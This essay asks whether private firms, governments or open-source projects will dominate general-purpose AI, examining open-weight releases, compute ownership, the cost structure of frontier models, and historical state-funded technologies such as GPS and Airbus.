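# Will private firms, governments or open-source projects dominate general-purpose AI?

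## What does it mean for private firms to dominate general-purpose AI?

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, such as writing, coding and research. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are its best-known products. Many people expect private firms with global reach to dominate the technology, unrivalled by governments or open-source projects. One argument is that a state may pay for research but has little reason to turn the results into a product, sell it abroad and keep improving it against competitors. The other is that open-source projects, which publish what they make for anyone to use and change, cannot raise the money or organise the work fast enough to keep pace with the strongest commercial models.

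Firms now build most notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models from 2025, of which industry produced 87. Academia produced one, and the rest came from joint projects and other bodies. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The count relies on a list that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations. The list would probably leave out more modest government systems, such as a ministry's chatbot.

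The count also doesn't show who can use these models or on whose terms. To learn that, one has to look at what developers release.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections. Numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. Training adjusts the weights in response to the model's mistakes, and the final weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model or train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review by an international group of experts, distinguishes the model from the system built around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. The same review puts the cost of developing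 a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a developer that publishes its weights gives away much of what that money bought.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and users can reach the model only through the developer's products or a paid interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, even if the developer withholds details of the data and training. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a paper about a training run that outsiders can audit, puts the Chinese models Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM in this group. With an open-source model, the developer also provides, under a free licence, the code and the information about data that others need to study, modify and rebuild the model.

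People often call both kinds of release "open source", which obscures the difference between them. Downloaded weights are a bit like a compiled program, which the owner of a copy can run and patch without being able to see how it was made.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must release the parameters (the weights and other settings), the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". This information, which the OSI calls data information, does not have to include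 the data itself. A developer may withhold material that it cannot legally share, as long as it describes where the material came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered it, and lists the training data that others can find or buy.

Some think it is too lenient to accept information about the training data in place of the data itself. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that this remains contested, and reserves the label "fully open source" for releases that include the training data, such as the OLMo models from the non-profit institute Ai2.

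Whether or not the OSI's standard is lenient, hardly any well-known model meets it. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data information that the OSI asks for. This audit covered only well-known releases, however, and the report's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing its model's weights, data and training code. Stanford HAI likewise found that only 4 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came with open-source training code. A model can also carry an OSI-approved licence without meeting the OSI's AI definition. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have such a licence, but a licence only covers what people may do with the files they receive, and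 the developer still chooses which files to release.

The claim that "open source cannot keep up" therefore depends on what counts as open source. In the OSI's sense of the term, the claim is about a small number of projects, mostly at universities, public bodies and non-profits, but when applied to open-weight models it is about Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi), which are private companies.

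### Four meanings of domination

To dominate general-purpose AI most obviously means to build the most capable models. The usual measure is the frontier, the highest level of capability that any publicly available model has reached at a given date, though developers may have stronger models they have not released. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on 1 September 2026, and open-weight models held the next four. The index combines scores from many tests.

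Domination can also mean having most of the users and the revenue, though these do not always go together. In July 2026 Mozilla put open models at roughly a third of real-world AI use and 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative, drawing on the same research, put open models' share of use at 20%, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. These usage figures are imprecise, but both are at least five times the revenue share.

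Dominance could also be measured by compute, the processing power that developers need to train, test and run models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not capture every chip. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The model developers OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud providers. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading developers, including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world total. The companies that own the most chips therefore only partly overlap with those that have the best models, since Oracle, for example, owns many chips but is not known for its models.

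The remaining meaning is having the final say over use: deciding whether a model stays available, to whom, and for what.

Anthropic's experience in June 2026 shows how much these can differ. On 12 June, just after the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models, the US government ordered it to suspend access to them for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, although it objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order seemed to rest on a narrow way of getting around the model's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a workaround. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's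 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

For almost three weeks, a company with some of the strongest models in the world could not offer them to anyone. By its own account, it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. It led on capability and had the customers, but Google and Amazon owned most of the chips it ran on, and the government decided whether it could sell its models. If a similar order had covered an open-weight model, the government could have told the developer to stop serving it but could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

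### Private firms also release open models

The categories of private firms, governments and open-source projects overlap. "Private" describes who owns a developer and "open" describes how it releases a model, so a private company can release open models. Sorting models separately by ownership and release gives four combinations.

| | Closed release | Open release (at least the weights) |
|---|---|---|
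| **Private developer** | Claude Fable (Anthropic) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
| **Public developer** | No prominent example | Apertus (Swiss public consortium) |

A single firm can release both open-weight and closed models. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under a permissive licence and launched GPT-5 as a closed model. Firms have commercial reasons for releasing weights, and those reasons can change.

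The cell without an example may have examples that outsiders don't know about. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes a classified track of AI for national security, with its own data and rules, whose capabilities the public cannot see or measure. If Grogan is right, the most important government models would be the hardest to count.

Ownership is not always clear-cut either. Ai2 is private in the sense that no state runs it, but it is a non-profit, not really the kind of global firm the claim is about. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing released an early version of GLM in 2022, and the company Z.ai now develops it. The table is still useful because it shows what would change if an open model won. If Kimi overtook Claude, an open model would have beaten a closed one, but a private firm would still build the best model. The final say over the model's use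 would shift from the developer to its users, though, because a bank, a university or a foreign ministry with its own copy of Kimi could keep running it whatever Moonshot AI decided.

### A prediction from 2022 and a denial from 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, made an early statement of the claim in *Emerging Non-European Monopolies in the Global AI Market* (2022), a briefing about Europe's dependence on foreign AI. The briefing predicted that the gap between industry's private models and those open to the community "will remain substantial", because training needs so much data and compute. It also argued that new entrants were unlikely to raise enough money to compete, since the leading systems of the day had cost upwards of $9 million to $35 million to develop. It expected firms to keep their models closed because a developer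 that gave a model away would struggle to earn back what it had spent on training. Meta had just released a large model, OPT-175B, for others to download, but the institute judged this "likely a one-off attempt to increase public trust".

The briefing's point about money has held up, and costs that looked prohibitive in 2022 are now small compared with what frontier developers spend. Its view of who could raise that money is out of date. The briefing treated Anthropic as an unusual newcomer for having raised $580 million. According to Grogan, Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not exist when the institute wrote the briefing. OPT was also not a one-off, since Meta followed it with several generations of Llama models.

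The institute's underlying mistake was to treat "private" and "open to the community" as opposites, though I think that was an easy mistake to make in 2022. Companies later closed much of the gap themselves by publishing weights, and Epoch AI now estimates the average lag at about four months.

Grogan draws the opposite conclusion from the spread of open weights. He argues that training a foundation model, a large model that others adapt to their own purposes, at great scale "is not a durable competitive moat". He says each generation cost far more to train than the last but improved test scores by less. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4 million to $5 million and GPT-4 $60 million to $100 million. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning for a reported training cost of under $6 million, using published methods. If rivals can copy a capability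 that cheaply, prices fall towards the cost of running the model, and the company that paid for the original training cannot recover the money. Grogan expects the profits to go to companies with proprietary data, working deployments and their customers' trust. He expects governments to gain as well, because a state that holds the weights does not depend on a vendor's policies or finances.

Parts of this argument are weaker than they seem. Test scores have a ceiling, so gains measured in points must shrink as models approach it. Grogan gives the example of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where he says the score rose from roughly 70% with GPT-3 to 86.4% with GPT-4. The 70% belongs to GPT-3.5, a later and stronger model, and GPT-4 made less than half as many errors as even that model. The $6 million covers the final training run of DeepSeek's base model but not the research that came before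 it. Revenue had also not shifted to open models by the summer of 2026, when they were still earning 4% of it.

Even if Grogan is right about the economics, only developers that depend on selling access to closed models would be threatened. The open models he cites come from private firms (Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI), and most of the businesses he expects to profit are private too. He challenges private domination mainly by pointing out that governments could control how they use a model without having built it.

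Whether the claim holds therefore depends on several questions of fact. Do governments have reasons to bring models to market, what have they produced when they tried, and can they control the frontier by law or by purchase without building anything? Can an open-source community pay for a frontier training run without a large company behind it? How many months do open-weight models trail the frontier, do paying customers care about that delay, and will the firms that publish weights keep doing so? Cost affects the answers to all of these questions. If reaching the frontier keeps getting more expensive, few organisations of any kind will be able to try, and it matters a great deal why nearly all of those that can are companies.

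## Why does frontier AI favour a few large firms?

A frontier developer spends billions of dollars on chips, researchers, experiments and the final training run before anyone uses the model. This cost is the same however many requests the model later answers. After launch, each further request adds only the cost of some chip time and electricity. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) traces much of the industry's tendency towards concentration to this cost structure. It also includes the much smaller fixed cost of adapting a model to a particular use.

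### Average cost falls as sales grow

Let F be the fixed cost of developing a model, q the number of requests it answers, and c the cost of answering one request. Then:

average cost per request = F/q + c

The fixed cost per request (F/q) falls as the number of requests (q) grows. In an illustrative example, two firms each spend $6 billion on equally good models, pay 1 cent to answer each request and charge 3 cents.

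| | Larger firm | Smaller firm |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered (q) | 600 billion | 100 billion |
| Development cost per request (F/q) | 1 cent | 6 cents |
| Running cost per request (c) | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Average cost per request | 2 cents | 7 cents |
| Result at a price of 3 cents | $6 billion profit | $4 billion loss |

The smaller firm's only disadvantage is that it has fewer customers. After running costs it has $2 billion left, but another model on the same scale would cost $6 billion. The larger firm has $12 billion left, so it can spend twice as much on its next model as it did on its current one.

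A general-purpose model can also serve customers in almost any industry. The same model can edit text, plan holidays, find errors in code and give health advice, so customers in one industry help pay for a model that other industries use too. Economists call this an economy of scope.

Real running costs are higher than the example implies. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during the four months of 2025 when GPT-5 was its main model, and spent about $4 billion on inference, the computing that answers requests. That left a gross margin of around 30%, compared with the 60% to 80% typical of software companies. Free users accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending that year. A high cost per request (c) weakens the advantage of size, because both large and small firms pay it every time.

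F is easy to underestimate because published training costs, such as the $130 million of compute for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, usually cover only the final run. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on compute for all research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Anthropic spent more on compute for training than for inference in 2025, about $4.1 billion compared with $2.7 billion, according to Epoch AI's analysis of press reports.

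### What the leading firms spend and earn

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its accounts give an unusually detailed view of a frontier developer's finances. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for July to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses rose even faster, to $17.5 billion, turning a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million operating loss. The company mainly blamed computing capacity rented on short contracts. It also booked $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations, without which it would have made an operating profit.

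The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion, or roughly one year of revenue at that rate, is due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic can afford these commitments only if its revenue keeps rising or investors keep lending.

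The commitments also give large firms an advantage not included in the simple formula. Anthropic says it pays significantly more for short-term compute than for compute under multi-year deals. A firm that can commit hundreds of billions of dollars therefore gets a lower c as well as a lower F/q.

Compute spending has grown at a similar pace to revenue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the two companies' combined revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

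The companies that build the data centres spend far more. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, including $220 billion by Amazon. Some of that pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, Epoch AI estimates, and OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

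Government and academic laboratories ran many of the leading early AI supercomputers, such as Summit in the United States. Epoch AI found that the private sector's share of computing capacity in large AI clusters rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public clusters grew by 1.8 times a year and private ones by 2.7 times. The cost of the leading system roughly doubled every year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The underlying dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, although Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, in *GPU Clusters*, believe it represents the overall distribution fairly well.

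Industry's share of notable models has grown steadily over the past decade, reaching 91.6% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Google produced 191 notable models between 2014 and 2025, while Tsinghua and Stanford, the universities with the most, produced 26 each. Industry's models also used the most training compute.

### Loops that can widen a lead

In the worked example, the larger firm simply started with more customers. Feedback loops could make such a head start permanent, but the evidence is much stronger for some loops than for others.

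The best-documented reason is that a better model brings in more money, which buys more compute, which helps to make a better model. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), its compute spending then reportedly doubled, from around $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. It reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Investors paid for part of this spending, so revenue was not the only cause. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

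The same loop did not keep OpenAI ahead. In 2025 OpenAI had more revenue and compute than Anthropic, whose cloud bill was a little over 40% of OpenAI's. By the end of July 2026 Anthropic's revenue run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion. The true gap is smaller, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own share. Even so, Anthropic had at least caught up in about seven months.

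Users' requests and corrections can help to train the next model, which may attract more users. Korinek and Vipra accept that this happens but say that user data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite theoretical work by the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from users can favour the firm that is behind, if each extra batch of data helps much less than the last. For example, another million conversations would then help a newcomer much more than a leader that already has a billion.

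Owning data may matter more than collecting it from chatbot users. Gans's *Is market power in AI inevitable?* distinguishes the markets for training data, for the input data a model needs in use, and for the model's predictions. Training data mainly affects who can enter. Google can train on YouTube, and Meta on Facebook and Instagram, while less and less of the web is open to outsiders. Korinek and Vipra cite a survey which found that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Developers can replace some of the missing text with synthetic data generated by models, but that takes compute, so it mostly helps the firms that already have plenty.

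Scarce researchers also tend to go where the compute is, since they need it to work on the best models. Korinek and Vipra report that companies use access to compute as a recruiting tool, and that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022. That figure reflects movement from universities to companies, but it doesn't measure movement from small companies to large ones. Meta's hiring in 2025 is more direct evidence. Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay and promised their laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". But Meta was trying to catch up, so its offers also show that a rich firm that has fallen behind can use its money to attract researchers.

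Finally, cloud and chip companies invest in the developers that buy from them. By late 2024 Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, Amazon and Google's parent company had invested in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia had stakes in developers including OpenAI and France's Mistral. The developers spend some of this money on the investors' chips and cloud services. Sceptics fear that this circular financing has inflated demand, and that many new data centres will open into a glut like the one in fibre-optic cable in 2000 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The article argues, however, that customers with real revenue are buying the new capacity before it has power.

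Suppliers do make these investments, but there is less evidence that the investments entrench a single leader, since suppliers have so far financed several rivals at once. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing its own models, could use its position to strangle OpenAI. OpenAI has since signed cloud deals with Google and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, has agreed to rent a whole data centre to Anthropic, its direct competitor, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

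Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop that older digital businesses did not have. If a laboratory's own models help its staff to write code and do research, the laboratory with the best models will improve them fastest. In the extreme case, a model that could improve itself without human help would leave every competitor behind. This loop could do more than any other to create a monopoly, but it is also the hardest to observe because it depends on models that companies may not have released. AI was producing more than a quarter of Google's new code in late 2024, and the share has grown since, but Google's competitors have coding models too. The loop increases the leader's advantage only if its models are much better than everyone else's and further progress does not become difficult too quickly.

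### How many firms can the market support?

Korinek and Vipra's main worry is that AI will repeat the history of digital platforms. In many platform markets, a pioneer attracted many competitors, and they all lost money for years until a shake-out left one or a few firms with large profits. This happened partly because of economies of scale, users' reluctance to switch, and network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as others join. AI models also have economies of scale, and their users are somewhat reluctant to switch, but their network effects are weak, since a person who uses ChatGPT to edit a letter gains almost nothing when a neighbour signs up.

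AI also differs from platforms in how fast the fixed cost rises. The effect is easiest to see in the earlier example. Each request brings in 3 cents and costs 1 cent to answer, which leaves 2 cents towards development. A firm that has spent $6 billion therefore needs 300 billion requests to break even. If customers make 1,200 billion requests in total, there is room for four firms of equal size. If the cost of a competitive model doubles to $12 billion, there is room for two, and at $24 billion for only one. In symbols, the largest number of equal firms that can break even is:

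n = (p − c)Q/F

Here p is the price and Q is the total number of requests in the market. When F rises and nothing else changes, n falls and the industry moves towards a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several.

But Q rises too, because more capable models attract more customers. Korinek and Vipra wrote in 2024 that they could not tell whether the required investment or the expected profits would grow faster. Since then, revenue seems to have roughly kept up with investment. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, while their compute spending has grown three- to fourfold a year. This comparison is rough, since revenue is not profit and these are the two most successful firms. But it shows no sign that costs are growing so much faster than the market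 that only one developer could survive.

A lead in frontier AI can disappear quickly. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had produced models that ranked above the original GPT-4. One of them, xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra thought this showed how open the frontier was to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", but very few organisations can afford to spend that much.

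### What weakens the leaders

Frontier models lose their value within months. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for only 127 days, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base model within three months of its launch. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release but earned only about $2 billion in gross profit while it was the main model, though the research may also help with later models.

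This short life both helps and hurts competition. It stops a firm from living off one success for a decade, as a drug company can with a patent. But it also means that a challenger must raise F again every few months, and one that can afford a single frontier model may not be able to afford three in a row.

Customers can also switch providers, which keeps prices down. Korinek and Vipra looked at a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. It uses the Elo system from chess, in which a model with a lead of Δ points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) of the comparisons. In November 2024 OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, so it should win about 55% of their comparisons, a difference most customers would hardly notice.

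If products are that similar, sellers can undercut one another until the price falls to marginal cost, c, as Grogan expects to happen when copying is cheap. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra judged that the market was close to it. Such competition can last only as long as investors will cover the losses. Some developers gave up in 2024. Most of Inflection AI's staff moved to Microsoft, which paid Inflection $650 million for a licence, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

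Prices are probably further from that extreme now. According to Anthropic's filing, price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. Excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges, its operating margin was 15%. Customers who can switch have not driven Anthropic's prices down to its running costs.

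The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability also falls quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and that open models small enough for a consumer's graphics card reach frontier performance within a year. Followers can therefore match the leaders' earlier results for much less money, and open-weight developers depend heavily on this. Meanwhile, the leaders have moved on to more expensive models. High costs therefore protect a firm's position mainly among customers who will pay extra for the newest model, and much less in work that last year's model does well enough.

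### A few rivals, not one winner

Frontier AI in late 2026 is much better described as an oligopoly, where a few sellers are each large enough that their decisions affect the others, than as a monopoly, where there is only one seller. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top two places on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Compute also had no clear leader at the end of 2025. OpenAI may have had a narrow lead over Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but the uncertainty ranges in Epoch AI's estimates overlapped substantially. First place in both capability and revenue has changed hands, which would be strange in a monopoly.

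Parts of the supply chain are much closer to a monopoly than model development is. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. All the rival model developers depend on TSMC, including Google, which designs its own chips.

An oligopoly can still be bad for customers. Sevilla and colleagues point out that profits are often high in oligopolies because buyers have few alternatives. The number of leading firms could also shrink. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their combined share would rise from about 20% to about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and there is good reason to doubt that spending can keep growing that fast. The Next Web (2026) reported that the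 large cloud companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by only 23%. Eventually they will have to borrow much more or slow down. A slowdown would hurt the leaders, but it could also put challengers out of business if they depend on new investment to pay for each model.

These economics favour whoever can pay F repeatedly and spread it over a very large number of requests. That need not be a private company. In 2022 the US government allocated more than $50 billion to domestic chip research and manufacturing, which is more than Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. A large state could afford to develop a frontier model, but without customers it would have no sales to offset the cost, and it would have to pay for the next model a few months later.

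## Do governments lack the incentive to commercialise AI?

Those who expect private firms to dominate argue that a government won't recover the cost of a frontier model by selling access to it, as companies do. A public agency gains little by winning customers and takes a risk by trying, so it is unlikely to build a product that many people want. Without enough sales, they say, the government will have to ask taxpayers to fund every new model, and legislators will eventually refuse.

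The weak point is the claim that an agency gains little from commercialising AI. Some of its premises are about incentives, such as the idea that officials could sell a product but have no reason to. Others are about law or about capacity, such as a lack of engineers. A legislature can change a law in a year, but a shortage of engineers may last through several governments. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, so the legal premises in particular may not hold elsewhere.

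### Why an agency gains little from a popular product

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, compared a motor-vehicle registry in Massachusetts with a nearby McDonald's. The restaurant had more rules than the registry (its manual ran to six hundred pages) and paid its staff less. The two differed in what they gained from better service. Shorter queues bring McDonald's more customers and more money, while at the registry they attract drivers from other offices, which adds work without increasing the budget.

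A public chatbot would have the same problem. Suppose Congress gives an agency $1 billion a year to run one, and each request costs 1 cent to answer, as in the earlier example. The agency can answer 100 billion requests a year. If people send 150 billion, it has to turn a third of them away or ask for another $500 million. A company charging 3 cents a request would earn an extra $1 billion, after running costs, from the additional 50 billion requests.

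The agency could charge 3 cents too, but US law would require it to pay the money into the Treasury unless a statute let it keep the money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, explained in a decision about payments for water that the main purpose of this rule is to keep public money under Congress's control. The agency's lack of incentive therefore comes from the law. Wilson mentions one exception Congress has made, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company that can keep its surplus. Congress could presumably set up a public AI company on similar terms.

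Officials do get blamed for failure, which gives them an incentive to be cautious. Wilson's registry manager gets little credit for contented drivers but has to worry about complaints to the legislature. LawAI, a legal think tank, gives a small example of this caution in *US Tech Force*, its analysis of a federal scheme to recruit technologists. Agencies could let recruits start on interim security clearances, which can save months, but they use them unevenly, perhaps because they overestimate the risk that final clearance will be denied. LawAI advises that staff need to know they have "cover" from their leaders. An official who launched a public chatbot would need a lot of cover, because a chatbot that advises millions of people on tax and health is bound to make some mistakes.

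Budgets are both a legal and a political problem. Most US agencies get their money a year at a time and must return what they don't spend. They generally cannot commit funds that Congress has yet to provide, so they would struggle to sign the multi-year compute contracts that get Anthropic a lower price. Political priorities also shift. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) counted nearly 378,000 departures from the federal workforce in 2025 and about 127,000 hires, after executive orders that aimed to shrink it. The orders were not about AI, but a public AI laboratory would have had to operate under them. In December 2025 the government announced the Tech Force, which aims to hire about 1,000 technologists a year for terms of one or two years, and told agencies to fund it from their own budgets.

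Low pay mainly limits governments' capacity to commercialise AI, rather than their incentive. Fortune (2025) put expected Tech Force salaries at $150,000 to $200,000, far below what frontier developers offer their best researchers. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood argues that hiring is the biggest obstacle to a public rival to the AI industry, and that money alone would not remove it, because good engineers also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports high performers. Lockwood works in AI infrastructure and is hardly neutral, but also describes a way around government pay limits. The Department of Energy pays contractors to run its national laboratories, as UT-Battelle does at Oak Ridge, and contractors can set their own salaries.

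Slow purchasing also limits capacity, though legal rules cause much of the delay. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that, according to leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs, a contract under the standard rules can take two years to award. GPT-5 lasted less than a fifth of that time. Agencies can move faster by other routes. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed up four leading AI companies, for up to $200 million each, under its power to make agreements outside the standard rules.

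Even an agency with a good product might hold back, because US policy is to leave commercial work to companies. An older circular from the Office of Management and Budget stated that "the Government should not compete with its citizens." The 2003 version, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Agencies* quotes, describes a longstanding policy of relying on the private sector for commercial services. The government set this policy itself and could drop it if it wanted to compete.

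The remaining premise is that governments have little incentive to serve customers abroad. An American agency answers to American voters and gains little by helping a Brazilian user edit a letter, while a company earns the same 3 cents whether the user is Brazilian or American. An agency that serves only its own citizens gives up much of the scale that makes a frontier model affordable.

### Four technologies that states paid for

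If these premises are right, we would expect states to pay for new technologies and leave others to sell them. Three of the four best-known cases roughly fit that pattern, but the fourth, Airbus, does not.

| | Who paid | Who built it | Who commercialised it | What the state kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manhattan Project** | US government | The Army, universities and contractors such as DuPont | Reactor makers and power companies, mostly after a 1954 law let them own reactors | The weapons, the patents and control over nuclear material |
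| **ARPANET and the internet** | US Defense Department, then the National Science Foundation (NSF) | Universities and contractors such as BBN | Private network operators and web companies | Oversight of the domain-name system until 2016 |
| **GPS** | US Defense Department | Contractors such as Rockwell | Makers of receivers, phones and maps | The satellites and the signal |
| **Airbus** | European governments and aircraft makers | State-owned and private aircraft makers | Airbus itself | Shares, and repayments from sales |

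The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, shows how far these constraints can give way in an emergency. It cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, which Anthropic would spend on compute in about a year at its latest rate. The Army lacked plutonium engineers, so it used those of the chemical manufacturer DuPont. OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a history from the US Department of Energy, says the company designed, built and ran the reactors at Hanford in Washington State. DuPont's executives thought regular production in 1945 was possible if every assumption turned out well, but unlikely. The government went ahead anyway and protected the company against any losses. DuPont, afraid of being called a war profiteer again, took a fee of one dollar and left all patent rights to the government.

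The lack of a commercial incentive did no harm because no one had to sell the bomb. But the arrangement depended on the war. DuPont asked to leave in September 1945, and refused when the Secretary of War pleaded with it to stay. It came back in 1950 to build new reactors, after insisting on a letter from President Truman about their importance to national security. A state can use a company's engineers this way for one urgent project, but frontier AI needs a new project every few months, and it would be hard to get companies to keep doing that for a one-dollar fee.

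The internet fits the argument best. ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, paid for the ARPANET, which grew into the internet. By 1971 the network worked, but ARPA had no legal authority to operate a communications service. History of Computer Communications' *Networking* records that ARPA's Larry Roberts therefore looked for a private owner. AT&T turned him down, and BBN, which had built the network's switching computers, showed little interest. At this stage the private firms lacked the incentive, since neither saw a business worth having.

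NSF later paid for a larger backbone, NSFNET, that linked research networks across the country. Its rules limited commercial traffic, so in 1991 commercial networks set up their own exchange for the traffic it didn't allow, as described in the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*. By then NSF was planning to stop running the network. It could have kept a profitable network if Congress had let it. But according to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), Stephen Wolff, who ran its networking programme, thought NSF's role was to create the first demand and that a government body should not compete with viable businesses. NSF handed its traffic to private operators and shut the backbone down in 1995.

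GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is a counterexample to the premise about foreign users. The US military pays for the satellites, and anyone in the world can use the civilian signal for free. American law forbids direct user fees. The military needed the satellites for itself, and serving another user costs it nothing, so c is zero in the notation of the previous section. But every chatbot answer uses compute, so a state that offered its model to the world for free would pay more with each additional user. Europe and China built their own navigation systems despite having free access to GPS, partly because they did not want to depend on the American military.

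Airbus is the hardest case for the argument. France and Germany launched it in 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers, and Spain and Britain joined later. The governments lent the manufacturers part of the cost of developing each aircraft, and Airbus repaid them out of sales, so the governments bore much of the loss if an aircraft sold badly. Airbus sold few aircraft in its first years but has delivered more airliners than Boeing every year since 2019, mostly to customers outside the founding countries. France, Germany and Spain still own about a quarter of it. The World Trade Organization ruled that some of the loans were subsidies that harmed Boeing, though it also ruled against American support for Boeing.

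Hardly any of the premises applied to Airbus, because its founding governments worked through a company. Airbus could keep its revenue, set its own wages and sell wherever it liked. The governments also had a strong reason to look for foreign customers, since their home markets were too small to pay for an airliner. But they did not have to move quickly. Airbus still sells versions of the A320, which first flew in 1987, and its lenders could wait many years for their money. A state-backed AI company might have only a few months to earn back the cost of a model.

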